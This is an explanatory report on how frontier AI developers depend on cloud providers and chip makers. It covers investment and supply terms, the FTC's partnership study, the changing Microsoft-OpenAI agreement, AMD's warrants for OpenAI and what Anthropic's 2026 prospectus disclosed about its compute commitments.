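# Disclosure of cloud, chip and investment partnerships by frontier AI developers

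## How AI developers, cloud providers and chip makers depend on one another

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their work takes enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips in data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from cloud providers, companies that hire out data-centre capacity. The largest cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have also invested billions of dollars in the developers that rent from them. A strategic partnership is a lasting arrangement in which a supplier of compute or chips has another tie to the developer, such as a shareholding, the right to resell its models or access to its technology.

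### The layers of the industry

Chips are the bottom layer. Nvidia and AMD design graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for computer graphics but suit AI because they carry out many calculations at once. Both companies rely on specialist manufacturers, mainly the Taiwanese company TSMC, to make their chips. Amazon (Trainium), Google (tensor processing units, or TPUs) and Microsoft (Maia) also design AI chips.

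For years, customers could use a cloud provider's own chips only by renting them in that provider's cloud. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection agency, described this restriction in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a study of three partnerships with evidence up to September 2024. The restriction has since loosened. In October 2026 Oracle, another cloud provider, announced that it would offer Google's TPU chips to its customers, according to UA.News' *Oracle to expand Nvidia deal and add Google and Cerebras chips*.

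Data centres and cloud services form the next layer. A data centre first needs land and permits, then chips, fast networks to connect them, cooling and a large supply of electricity. In the model layer above, developers collect data and train models. The last layer is applications, the part most people see, such as chatbots, coding assistants and the summaries at the top of search pages.

A company can work in several layers. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains its Gemini models and puts them into its search engine. Anthropic works mainly in the top two layers, models and applications, and has to buy chips and cloud services.

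### Why developers rent

Training a model means adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Meta trained Llama 3, a model from 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), or roughly 112 million novels by the FTC staff's estimate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. One of the cloud providers in the FTC's study explained that developers want so much compute because the quality of a model's results had come to depend mostly on how much was used to train it.

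Running a finished model, known as inference, requires additional chips. Every answer uses chip time, so costs rise with the number of users and the length of their tasks. Compute is Anthropic's largest expense, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

Few developers could build all this for themselves. Oracle plans capital spending of $90 billion to $95 billion in its 2027 financial year, nearly twice the annualised revenue of OpenAI, one of its biggest customers. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), a German stock-market article, cites a Wall Street Journal estimate of about $50 billion for that revenue.

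Timing adds to the risk, because a developer has to order capacity years before it knows how many customers it will have. Amodei has said that misjudging growth by a single year could bankrupt a company in Anthropic's position. Renting spares the developer the cost of construction, but a long contract with fixed payments carries much of the same risk. The supplier may be safer, since one cloud provider reasoned in an internal document read by FTC staff that if its AI partner defaulted, it could resell the capacity or use it for its own products.

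### Four roles for one partner

A cloud provider can be an investor in a developer, its supplier, a reseller of its models and its competitor, all at once. Amazon and Anthropic show how this works, with each arrow standing for something that passes from one party to the next:

- Investor: Amazon → money → Anthropic → shares, and loans that can become shares → Amazon
- Supplier: Amazon → chips and data-centre capacity → Anthropic → payment → Amazon
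- Reseller: Anthropic → Claude → Amazon → business customers → payment → Amazon → the payment less a fee → Anthropic
- Competitor: Amazon → rival AI models → business customers ← Claude ← Anthropic

The first two lines together form a loop, in which money that Amazon invests in Anthropic can return to Amazon as payment for chips and data centres. This arrangement is known as circular financing. It is not necessarily a sham, since Anthropic does use the chips, but it makes the supplier's sales harder to interpret because the supplier's own money funds part of the demand for its products.

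Amazon resells Claude through Bedrock, a service on which businesses choose among models from several developers. The customer pays through an existing Amazon account and may never sign a contract with Anthropic. In April 2026, Anthropic said more than 100,000 customers were running Claude this way. Amazon therefore bills customers for a product that competes with its own, and it sees the commercial terms. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, that relying on so few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest", according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

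AI developers also help chip makers design their chips. According to Amazon, Anthropic's engineers talk almost daily with the Amazon unit that designs Trainium, and their experience of training Claude shapes the next generation of the chip. This collaboration gets the developer better hardware but makes it harder to leave the supplier, because the developer tunes its models and software to a particular chip. Moving them to another takes a great deal of engineering and can reduce performance. Mondaq's *What the OpenAI/Microsoft and Anthropic/Amazon Deals Reveal about Power, Optionality and Value* points out that, in both partnerships, this technical dependence can outlast any clause in a contract. Anthropic has limited the problem by using chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia.

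### Five terms

Five financial and contractual terms come up often in these deals. Suppose a cloud provider called Northcloud does business with a small AI developer called Larch.

*Equity* is ownership of part of a company. If Larch has 100 shares and Northcloud buys 10 of them, Northcloud owns a tenth of Larch.

A *convertible note* is a loan that the lender can turn into shares on agreed terms. For example, if Northcloud lends Larch $10 million and Larch's value then rises sharply, Northcloud can take shares at the agreed price instead of repayment.

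A *non-voting share* gives its holder a claim on the company's value but no vote at shareholder meetings. If Northcloud's 10 shares in Larch are non-voting, Northcloud gains when Larch's value rises but cannot vote for Larch's directors.

A *minimum commitment* is an amount the developer must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. For example, if Larch promises Northcloud $5 million a year but uses only $3 million worth of computing in a year, it still owes $5 million for that year.

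*Exclusivity* is a promise to deal with only one partner for a particular purpose. For example, if Larch agrees to train its models only in Northcloud's data centres, it has to turn down a cheaper offer from a rival cloud provider.

Real partnerships combine these arrangements. Amazon and Google both hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Amazon also holds convertible notes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon therefore stands to gain more from Anthropic's success than its shares alone would suggest, and a measure based on voting rights would miss its stake entirely.

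### From one partner to many

The pattern began in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) explained that its research needed a lot of capital for computing power. It chose to raise the money by licensing some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner, because it thought that building a product, the obvious way to raise money, would change its focus. By 2020 Microsoft had built a supercomputer for OpenAI's sole use. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft (2023) extended the partnership, remained the exclusive cloud provider and announced that it would put OpenAI's models into its own consumer and business products.

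Anthropic had two large backers, Google and Amazon, almost from the start. In February 2023 it chose Google Cloud, saying it wanted access to Google's GPUs and TPUs (Anthropic, 2023). Google also invested $300 million for a reported 10% stake (Meyer, 2023). That September, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion for a minority stake and became Anthropic's main cloud provider (Anthropic, *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon*). Google promised up to $2 billion more a month later. By January 2025, according to public figures gathered by FTC staff, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion.

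These pairs began to overlap in late 2025. In October Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute, but kept a stake of roughly 27% in the company (Microsoft, 2025). A month later Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy capacity on Microsoft's cloud (Business Standard, *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI*, 2025). In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to index.vn, and OpenAI greatly enlarged its contract for Amazon's cloud. In April OpenAI announced that it could now sell all its products through any cloud provider and that Microsoft's licence to its technology was no longer exclusive (OpenAI, 2026).

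In November 2026 a smaller supplier, the cloud company TensorWave, also agreed to provide OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity built on AMD chips over six years (Dina, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, 2026). The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw. In the same month Anthropic became the first frontier developer to list on a stock exchange as a company in its own right. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought a total of $26 billion of its shares in a private sale alongside the listing (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Anthropic's shareholders now include companies that design AI chips, the company that manufactures most of those chips, a maker of memory chips and the three largest cloud providers.

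### The position in December 2026

The main American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI is the AI business of the rocket company SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. Nvidia is still the dominant designer of training chips. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle are the biggest cloud suppliers to the developers that rent computing power, and specialists such as CoreWeave and Cerebras have smaller contracts.

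Google, Meta and SpaceXAI own much of their own compute, so unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, they can train a model without depending on a rival's permission or chip deliveries. But owning compute doesn't make them self-sufficient. Google was planning in June 2026 to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Meta has signed contracts worth $65.2 billion for outside computing power, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) from AIStockWire, a newsletter that tracks such deals. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor, and Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists it among Anthropic's suppliers.

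Suppliers depend on the developers too. On December 4, 2026, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's growth had stalled, Oracle's shares fell 9.4%, CoreWeave's 12.2% and Cerebras's 17.7%. OpenAI's contract could account for about 45% of Oracle's order backlog, according to *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz*. This is an upper estimate because it divides the contract's full value by the latest reported backlog. Oracle does not publish the actual share. OpenAI has also partly reversed the usual roles by lending $1 billion to Cerebras, its supplier, and it holds rights to buy Cerebras shares. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has warned that several chip makers may be planning their output around the same few buyers, according to fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*.

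How much outsiders can learn about these ties depends largely on circumstance. Anthropic published the terms of its largest contracts in a filing because it wanted to sell shares to the public. OpenAI, which may list in 2027, has made no such filing, and for most of the contract value that AIStockWire attributes to it, no one has disclosed whether or how OpenAI could cancel. The FTC used its legal powers to obtain the agreements behind three partnerships, but it aggregated or anonymised the confidential parts before publishing what it learned. Investors, customers, competitors and governments have reasons to want more disclosure, and the companies have reasons to keep some details private. It remains open what outsiders need to know and who should have to tell them.

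## What the partnership contracts contain

A strategic partnership binds a developer and its supplier through several interdependent agreements but leaves them as separate companies. In the case of Northcloud and Larch, the invented companies from the previous section, Northcloud buys shares in Larch, and Larch promises to spend much of the money on Northcloud's servers. Northcloud also gets rights that few shareholders or suppliers have, such as a licence to Larch's models or access to its weekly sales figures. If Northcloud instead bought Larch outright, the deal would be a merger and Northcloud would decide what Larch did. If it bought a tenth of the shares and just waited for them to gain value, it would be a passive investor. If Larch only rented servers at the going rate, the two would have an ordinary supply contract.

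Deals that combine hiring and licensing are a borderline case. In 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google each reportedly hired leading staff from a smaller developer (Inflection, Adept and Character.AI respectively) and licensed its technology without buying the company. The developer remains a separate company, but without many of the people who would have made it a useful partner.

Telling these deals apart requires reading the contracts, which companies seldom publish in full. Most of what outsiders know comes from an FTC study, a lawsuit and a few securities filings.

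### How the FTC staff obtained the contracts

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to hand over their agreements for three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand written answers about a company's business and its relations with other companies, even without a specific law-enforcement purpose. The FTC also requested side letters, details of regular meetings between the partners, senior managers' documents on exclusivity since 2022, and anything the companies had already given to other governments. The companies supplied evidence until September 2024, and FTC staff published their findings in January 2025.

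Because the staff had to protect trade secrets, they often wrote that "at least one" cloud provider had a certain right without naming the provider. The study is therefore good evidence that a term exists in these contracts, but it doesn't reliably show how common the term is. The staff did not judge whether any of the terms were illegal or measure their effect on competition.

The companies' announcements had already covered the size of the investments, the main cloud provider and some of the joint work on chips. The documents added more about how the partners shared information and restricted each other, and why they had made the deals.

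### Equity, revenue and cloud spending

Press reports had already described Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic. But more than five years after Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, the staff could find no public disclosure of what kind of stake it held. According to internal documents, some of the companies had considered whether a cloud provider might one day buy its partner outright, though others were less receptive.

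Under a *revenue share*, one company pays the other a percentage of its sales. If Larch owes Northcloud 20% and sells $10 million of access to its models, it pays $2 million, even if it loses money that year. Journalists had reported such agreements in all three partnerships. The staff confirmed from internal documents that several partnerships had them, but blacked out how they worked.

The developers also had to spend large sums on their partners' clouds. According to press reports the staff collected, Anthropic promised Amazon at least $4 billion over five years, as much as Amazon had first agreed to invest. It promised Google at least $3 billion, more than the $2.55 billion Google had put in by then. The staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the investments and the cloud contracts as linked, and this link makes the financing circular. One provider listed the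 chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. However, one cloud provider had said publicly that separate teams negotiated its investment and the cloud contract.

Developers got some of their compute at a discount, sometimes one much larger than certain advertised discounts. Advertised discounts can also be large. Google, for example, offered about 56% off some GPU services over three years. The staff did not collect the prices other big customers had negotiated privately, so they could not tell whether the partners got special treatment. Discounts can be worth a great deal to a developer and still not appear in any published investment figure.

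### Consultation, board seats and exclusivity

A *consultation right* means that the developer must listen to its partner's advice but can ignore it. In at least one partnership, the cloud provider's executives could advise the developer, and at least one provider received advance notice of important decisions. The staff blacked out most of the detail about what these rights covered.

Board rights may let a partner appoint a director, who votes on strategy and budgets, or an observer, who can attend board meetings but not vote. Microsoft had an observer seat at OpenAI until July 2024. When it gave up the seat, a spokesperson said that Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI, which planned to hold regular meetings for its stakeholders. Reid Hoffman, a technology investor, sat on the boards of both companies for more than three years. The staff found that some partners used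 their rights more than others, so a contract is only a rough guide to a partner's influence.

*Parity* terms are less restrictive than exclusivity. The developer can deal with other companies but has to treat its partner at least as well. One cloud provider described seeking parity in models' release dates, features, prices and marketing, and in what salespeople earned for selling them. At least one partnership effectively stopped the developer from releasing a model through its own service before it was ready on the partner's cloud, and from keeping a substantially better model for its own customers. A business could not have inferred these limits from a press release saying that a model was available on the partner's cloud.

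### Technology, staff and information

Several partnerships gave the cloud provider access to the developer's models, training methods or source code, sometimes with the right to test or sell products based on them. One provider described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were competitive. Executives at one provider agreed that it made little sense to pay to develop the same technology twice. A partner that is learning to build its own models may become a stronger rival to the developer, while one that has stopped trying to do so depends on the developer but may want more control over it.

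At least one partnership let the companies exchange employees, because contracts and manuals can't convey everything about a technology. An engineer might spend most of the week working on a team at the other company. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology. The exchange can also help the developer, because its partner's engineers can fix server failures and make the models run faster.

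Data can move in both directions between partners. At least one cloud provider had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. A model can learn from another model's answers much as it learns from text written by people. In at least one case, a developer wanted data from its partner's products for its own training. One company's internal document described the risk that a cloud provider might "clone" its partner's research.

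The cloud providers also learned a lot about the developers' businesses. One saw customer counts for the developer's direct service and followed its revenue from week to week. Without the partnership, it might have seen only the sales made through its own cloud. At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. One provider called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" for future AI infrastructure needs, knowledge that is valuable to a company deciding where to build data centres.

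A cloud provider can gain some of this advantage without a partnership, because selling many developers' models lets it see which models customers use. Microsoft had nearly 1,700 models in its catalogue in May 2024. A disclosure rule that covered only investments would miss what providers learn this way.

Joint chip design helps the cloud providers as well. One participant estimated that it had improved the chips' performance for their price. At least one provider also worked with its partner because it didn't want a major developer to train only on a competitor's chips.

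### The cost of leaving

All these terms add to *switching costs*, the money and time a developer would need to move to another supplier. A developer that leaves early still owes the rest of its minimum commitment while also paying its new supplier. Cloud providers may also charge customers for moving data out. The staff thought that the contracts' requirements together could turn developers into long-term customers of their investors.

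Switching suppliers also takes technical work. Nvidia's CUDA software works only with Nvidia chips, and Amazon's Neuron software only with Amazon's, so a developer that changes chips has to rewrite the code that controls them. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's Azure cloud in July 2019, and a change to its public code suggested that the move was still going on 17 months later.

### How the Microsoft and OpenAI agreement changed

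Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their agreement several times. The main terms developed as follows:

| Term | 2019 to 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's financial interest | A share of profits up to a cap | About 27% of the company, with no cap on returns | Still a major shareholder, with 24% by September |
| Rights to technology | Exclusive licence | Exclusive licence | Non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032 |
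| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Rate not published | Continue until a panel verifies artificial general intelligence | Continue through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Cloud | Azure only | Some products on Azure only, others on any cloud | Any cloud, but products appear first on Azure |
| Who decides that artificial general intelligence exists | OpenAI's board | An independent panel has to confirm it | No longer matters for the payments |

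*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI described the technologies it planned to license as "pre-AGI". Microsoft's commercial rights would therefore not cover AGI, the technology that OpenAI had been founded to build. The companies did not publish the contract, and the definition of AGI that set this limit stayed secret for almost seven years.

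Microsoft and OpenAI's 36-page contract from 2019 became a public exhibit in spring 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, alleged that the company had abandoned its nonprofit mission. The contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This leaves much open to dispute, including how to count kinds of work and whether a model has to do the work in practice or only in tests. Under the early agreement, OpenAI's own board could decide whether the company had achieved AGI, even though declaring it would have limited what OpenAI owed its largest investor.

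The trial also gave the public more information about the finances of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that Microsoft earned income from OpenAI's payments for Azure, a share of OpenAI's profits and the rising value of its investment. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Microsoft had given OpenAI cheaper computing early on and expected some promotional benefit in return, according to Quartz (2026).

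Journalists had reported in January 2023 that Microsoft's profits from OpenAI had a cap of $92 billion. At the trial, Musk's lawyer produced a memo from the same month in which Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave the board that figure as the return on a total investment of $13 billion. California Insider reported that the target would grow with inflation and, from 2025, by a further 20% a year until OpenAI had paid it. Leaving out inflation and any payments along the way, four increases would give:

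$92 billion × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ $191 billion

The real ceiling could therefore have risen to more than twice the published one. Nadella replied that the investment could just as easily have returned nothing.

Some of the evidence concerned influence that was not written into any contract. When OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, he and other insiders asked Nadella for his opinion on possible new directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. One of the people he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later joined the board. Nadella said that OpenAI could have ignored him. Earlier court records had redacted the candidates' names, which GeekWire learned from the testimony. Nadella also testified that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual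 property but no control over the company, according to Redmondmag (2026). Someone who read only the contract would probably agree with him, but would not learn about these conversations.

OpenAI and Microsoft announced the later versions themselves. They ended Azure's general exclusivity in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). That October, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft's stake was worth roughly $135 billion, and an independent panel would have to confirm any declaration of AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. It could develop products with other companies, but any offered through an API (a connection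 that lets customers' software use a model) had to run on Azure. Microsoft could still use OpenAI technology other than its research to build competing systems, according to TBPN Digest (2025).

These terms lasted six months. When OpenAI announced Amazon's investment on February 27, 2026, it and Microsoft stated that their own relationship had not changed, that Microsoft still had its exclusive licence, and that the definition of AGI remained the same. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). On April 27, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the exclusivity. In return, Microsoft no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

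The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. OpenAI wrote only that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), a software developer who traced the clause through the companies' statements, concluded that it was no longer in effect. This is clearly true of the payments, which now end on a set date or at a maximum amount. The announcement also gives Microsoft's licence a fixed end date but doesn't say what happened to the panel.

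Journalists have reported that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue and that these payments are capped at $38 billion, but both figures are still unofficial. If they are right and the cap counts only payments under the new deal, OpenAI would reach the cap after earning $190 billion in revenue.

Microsoft now publishes some of the financial results of its partnership with OpenAI because it has to report to its shareholders. It received $10 billion from OpenAI between July and September 2026, almost 11% of its total revenue, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). OpenAI owed it another $7.2 billion at the end of September. Microsoft did not say how much of the $10 billion was for cloud services and how much was revenue share, so investors can't tell how much of this income would remain after 2030. It also did not explain why its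 stake in OpenAI fell from 25% to 24% over the quarter.

### AMD's warrants for OpenAI

In the partnerships described so far, the supplier takes a stake in the developer. In October 2025, AMD instead offered OpenAI a *warrant*, a right to buy AMD shares later at a fixed price, as a reward for buying AMD's chips. OpenAI can buy up to 160 million shares for one cent each, as AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) shows.

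OpenAI earns its claim to the shares in stages, a process called vesting. The first group vests after AMD delivers chips that draw one gigawatt of power. For all 160 million to vest, OpenAI has to buy six gigawatts' worth, including purchases that approved third parties make for it. AMD's share price also has to reach certain targets, rising to $600 for the final group. Even after shares vest, OpenAI has to meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can buy them, and its right to buy them expires in October 2030.

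AMD blacked out the number of shares in each group. To see roughly how the deal works, suppose that each gigawatt earns the same number:

160 million shares ÷ 6 gigawatts ≈ 26.7 million shares per gigawatt

Scott (2026), in *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion*, put the value of the full warrant at about $72.6 billion in late November 2026, which implies a price of roughly $454 a share. The sums then look like this:

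| | One gigawatt | All six gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Shares earned | 26.7 million | 160 million |
| Price OpenAI pays for them | $267,000 | $1.6 million |
| Value at $454 a share | $12.1 billion | $72.6 billion |
| Value at $600 a share | $16 billion | $96 billion |

OpenAI could not receive the full $72.6 billion at AMD's share price of $454. However many chips OpenAI bought, AMD's share price would have to rise by about a third before it could earn the final group of shares.

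AMD had 1.62 billion shares when it signed the deal, according to RTÉ. The full warrant covers new shares equal to 9.9% of that number, so OpenAI would own about 9% of the enlarged company. The other shareholders would own a smaller part of AMD, in effect paying for a discount on the chips OpenAI buys. The two companies agreed to treat the warrant as a sales discount for tax purposes.

OpenAI's purchases also raise AMD's sales, which may raise AMD's share price and make OpenAI's warrant more valuable. But OpenAI has committed to buying only the first gigawatt, which is much less than the headline figure.

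OpenAI and AMD had agreed to keep the warrant confidential except where the law required disclosure. AMD, a listed company, published it with its filing the day after signing. OpenAI's announcement gave the number of shares and gigawatts but referred only to "certain share-price targets". The filing gave the $600 figure and the limit on the binding order. If both companies had been private, the public might never have seen either.

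Suppliers have since made similar offers to other large customers. In February 2026 AMD gave Meta warrants for up to 10% of the company, with no share-price targets, alongside a deal for up to $60 billion of chips. Cerebras has granted warrants to OpenAI, Marvell to Google and Qualcomm to Amazon, according to Business Standard's *AMD's OpenAI, Meta chip deals trigger $1 billion quarterly charge*. AMD's shipments under the OpenAI and Meta deals are starting to grow. The warrants reduced its profit by $1.07 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although no cash changed hands. As of November neither customer had met all the conditions for taking shares. AMD expects to give more guidance in 2027 on when they might.

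## What Anthropic's 2026 prospectus revealed

Anthropic was a private company when it signed its largest supply contracts, so it could choose how much to tell the public about them. It lost most of that choice when it decided to hold an initial public offering (IPO). In June 2026 it sent a confidential draft of its prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It released the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, amended it on November 2, 10 and 17, and issued a final prospectus before trading began on November 19.

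Press releases and leaks had already covered several of the deals in the prospectus, so comparing the accounts can show what a legal duty to disclose added.

### Before and after the filing

In April 2026 Amazon announced that Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion on its cloud over ten years. Amazon would invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, "tied to certain commercial milestones" that it did not name. Google and Anthropic announced a large supply deal in the same month without giving a price. The Information, a technology news site, then reported that the deal was worth roughly $200 billion over five years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*.

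Reuters saw the confidential draft in September. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, and had to pay about 80% of it regardless of use or could not cancel it, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The public filing and its amendments then gave more detail:

| Subject | Known before | Added by the filing | Still missing |
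|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cloud contract | More than $100 billion over ten years | At least $110 billion by April 2036, even if Anthropic uses less | The contract itself |
| Google's cloud contract | A reported $200 billion over five years | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033, even if Anthropic uses less | The contract itself |
| Amazon's further investment | Up to $20 billion, on unnamed milestones | Payments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of compute | The levels |
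| Anthropic's use of compute | Chips from several makers | A cost of $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 | The split between types of chip |

Most of the new information concerned the conditions of the agreements. Amazon's announced figure was close to the actual minimum, but the announcement did not mention that Anthropic would owe the money even if the servers stood idle. The minimum for Google is far below the reported $200 billion. Zinner (2026) pointed out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that the two figures may cover different agreements, so the filing doesn't prove the earlier report wrong.

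Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to the October filing, including its financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Anthropic blacked out chip prices, the revenue targets behind Google's funding, the capacity targets behind Amazon's, and several of the prices at which loans turn into shares. US rules let a company withhold details it treats as private if they are not material (important to an investor's decision). Rijo's inventory includes two office leases but no cloud contract with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Investors had to rely on Anthropic's own summary of three contracts then worth at least $269 billion.

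Amazon and Google were also missing from the prospectus's sections on major shareholders and related parties. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traced this to Anthropic's definition, which counted only holders of voting shares. Neither company has any. Anthropic published their percentages on November 17, two days before trading began. The cloud company Akamai disclosed a contract with Anthropic worth about $11.6 billion, but the November 10 version of the prospectus does not name Akamai.

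### Minimums, maximums and estimates

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) describes the cloud commitments from the November 2 amendment. Anthropic kept the same minimums for Google and Amazon in its final prospectus. The SpaceXAI figure comes from the October filing.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Type of figure | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Minimum | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract and doesn't put it right |
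| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Minimum | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Minimum | If Microsoft seriously breaks the contract, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Maximum | 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
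| Google and others, for extra TPU chips | $125 billion to $150 billion | 2028 to 2031 | Estimate | Cost depends on delivery, price and other conditions |

The Google and Amazon contracts include a *true-up* clause, which requires Anthropic to pay any shortfall below their minimums, subject to some adjustments and exceptions.

SpaceXAI's $120.5 billion is a ceiling, and Anthropic could end up paying much less. It expects the cost to reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December 2026. Suppose Anthropic gave notice on both agreements at the end of March 2027 and paid the full rate from December until the end of June:

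$3.1 billion × 7 months = $21.7 billion

This amount excludes anything Anthropic paid before December, but it is less than a fifth of the headline figure. SpaceXAI can also cancel the agreements, so they give Anthropic more freedom but less security.

Anthropic left the extra TPU capacity out of its table of commitments. Adding it to the other four figures would give a total of roughly $522 billion to $547 billion. That total overstates what Anthropic must pay, because Anthropic can leave SpaceXAI and has only estimated the TPU cost. It is also too low as a forecast of spending, because Anthropic can buy more than the minimum from each cloud provider and has other suppliers, including Broadcom, from which it had agreed by October to lease $161.2 billion of equipment.

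Anthropic's October filing left the total for its computing commitments blank, so news outlets made their own estimates. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, estimated $475 billion for cloud services and up to $750 billion with chip leases included. MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warned against treating that figure as a fixed liability because it mixed commitments with potential spending. Anthropic disclosed a total of $895.4 billion on November 2 and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later.

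Some of the growth came from the deals themselves, and a single disclosure in September would have been out of date by the end of October. Google's minimum was $111.1 billion in the draft that Reuters saw, $114.5 billion in the October filing and $121.3 billion a week later. Between the draft and the October filing, Microsoft's minimum rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion, and SpaceXAI's maximum rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion.

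The timing of the payments matters more for Anthropic's survival than their total. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and much of the rest is spread over the years to 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion. It also had roughly $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover two years of such payments without any revenue or IPO proceeds.

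Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments than Anthropic has. Kahn pointed out that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion in contracted future revenue. It has been trying to move business customers to contracts with minimum payments.

### Amazon's stake and the 12% cap

The November 17 amendment put Amazon's stake after the offering at 14.7%. That would rise to 23.8% if Amazon converted all its notes, although its agreements with Anthropic cap its ownership at 12%. Anthropic then sold more shares than planned, which slightly diluted existing stakes, and the final prospectus lowered the two figures to 14.6% and 23.6% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

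The higher percentage is easy to reconstruct. Amazon owned 1.94 billion shares after the offering. Its remaining notes could become another 1.54 billion, which would raise both its own holding and the total number of Anthropic shares. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) gives that total as about 13.2 billion:

(1.94 + 1.54) ÷ (13.2 + 1.54) = 3.48 ÷ 14.74 ≈ 23.6%

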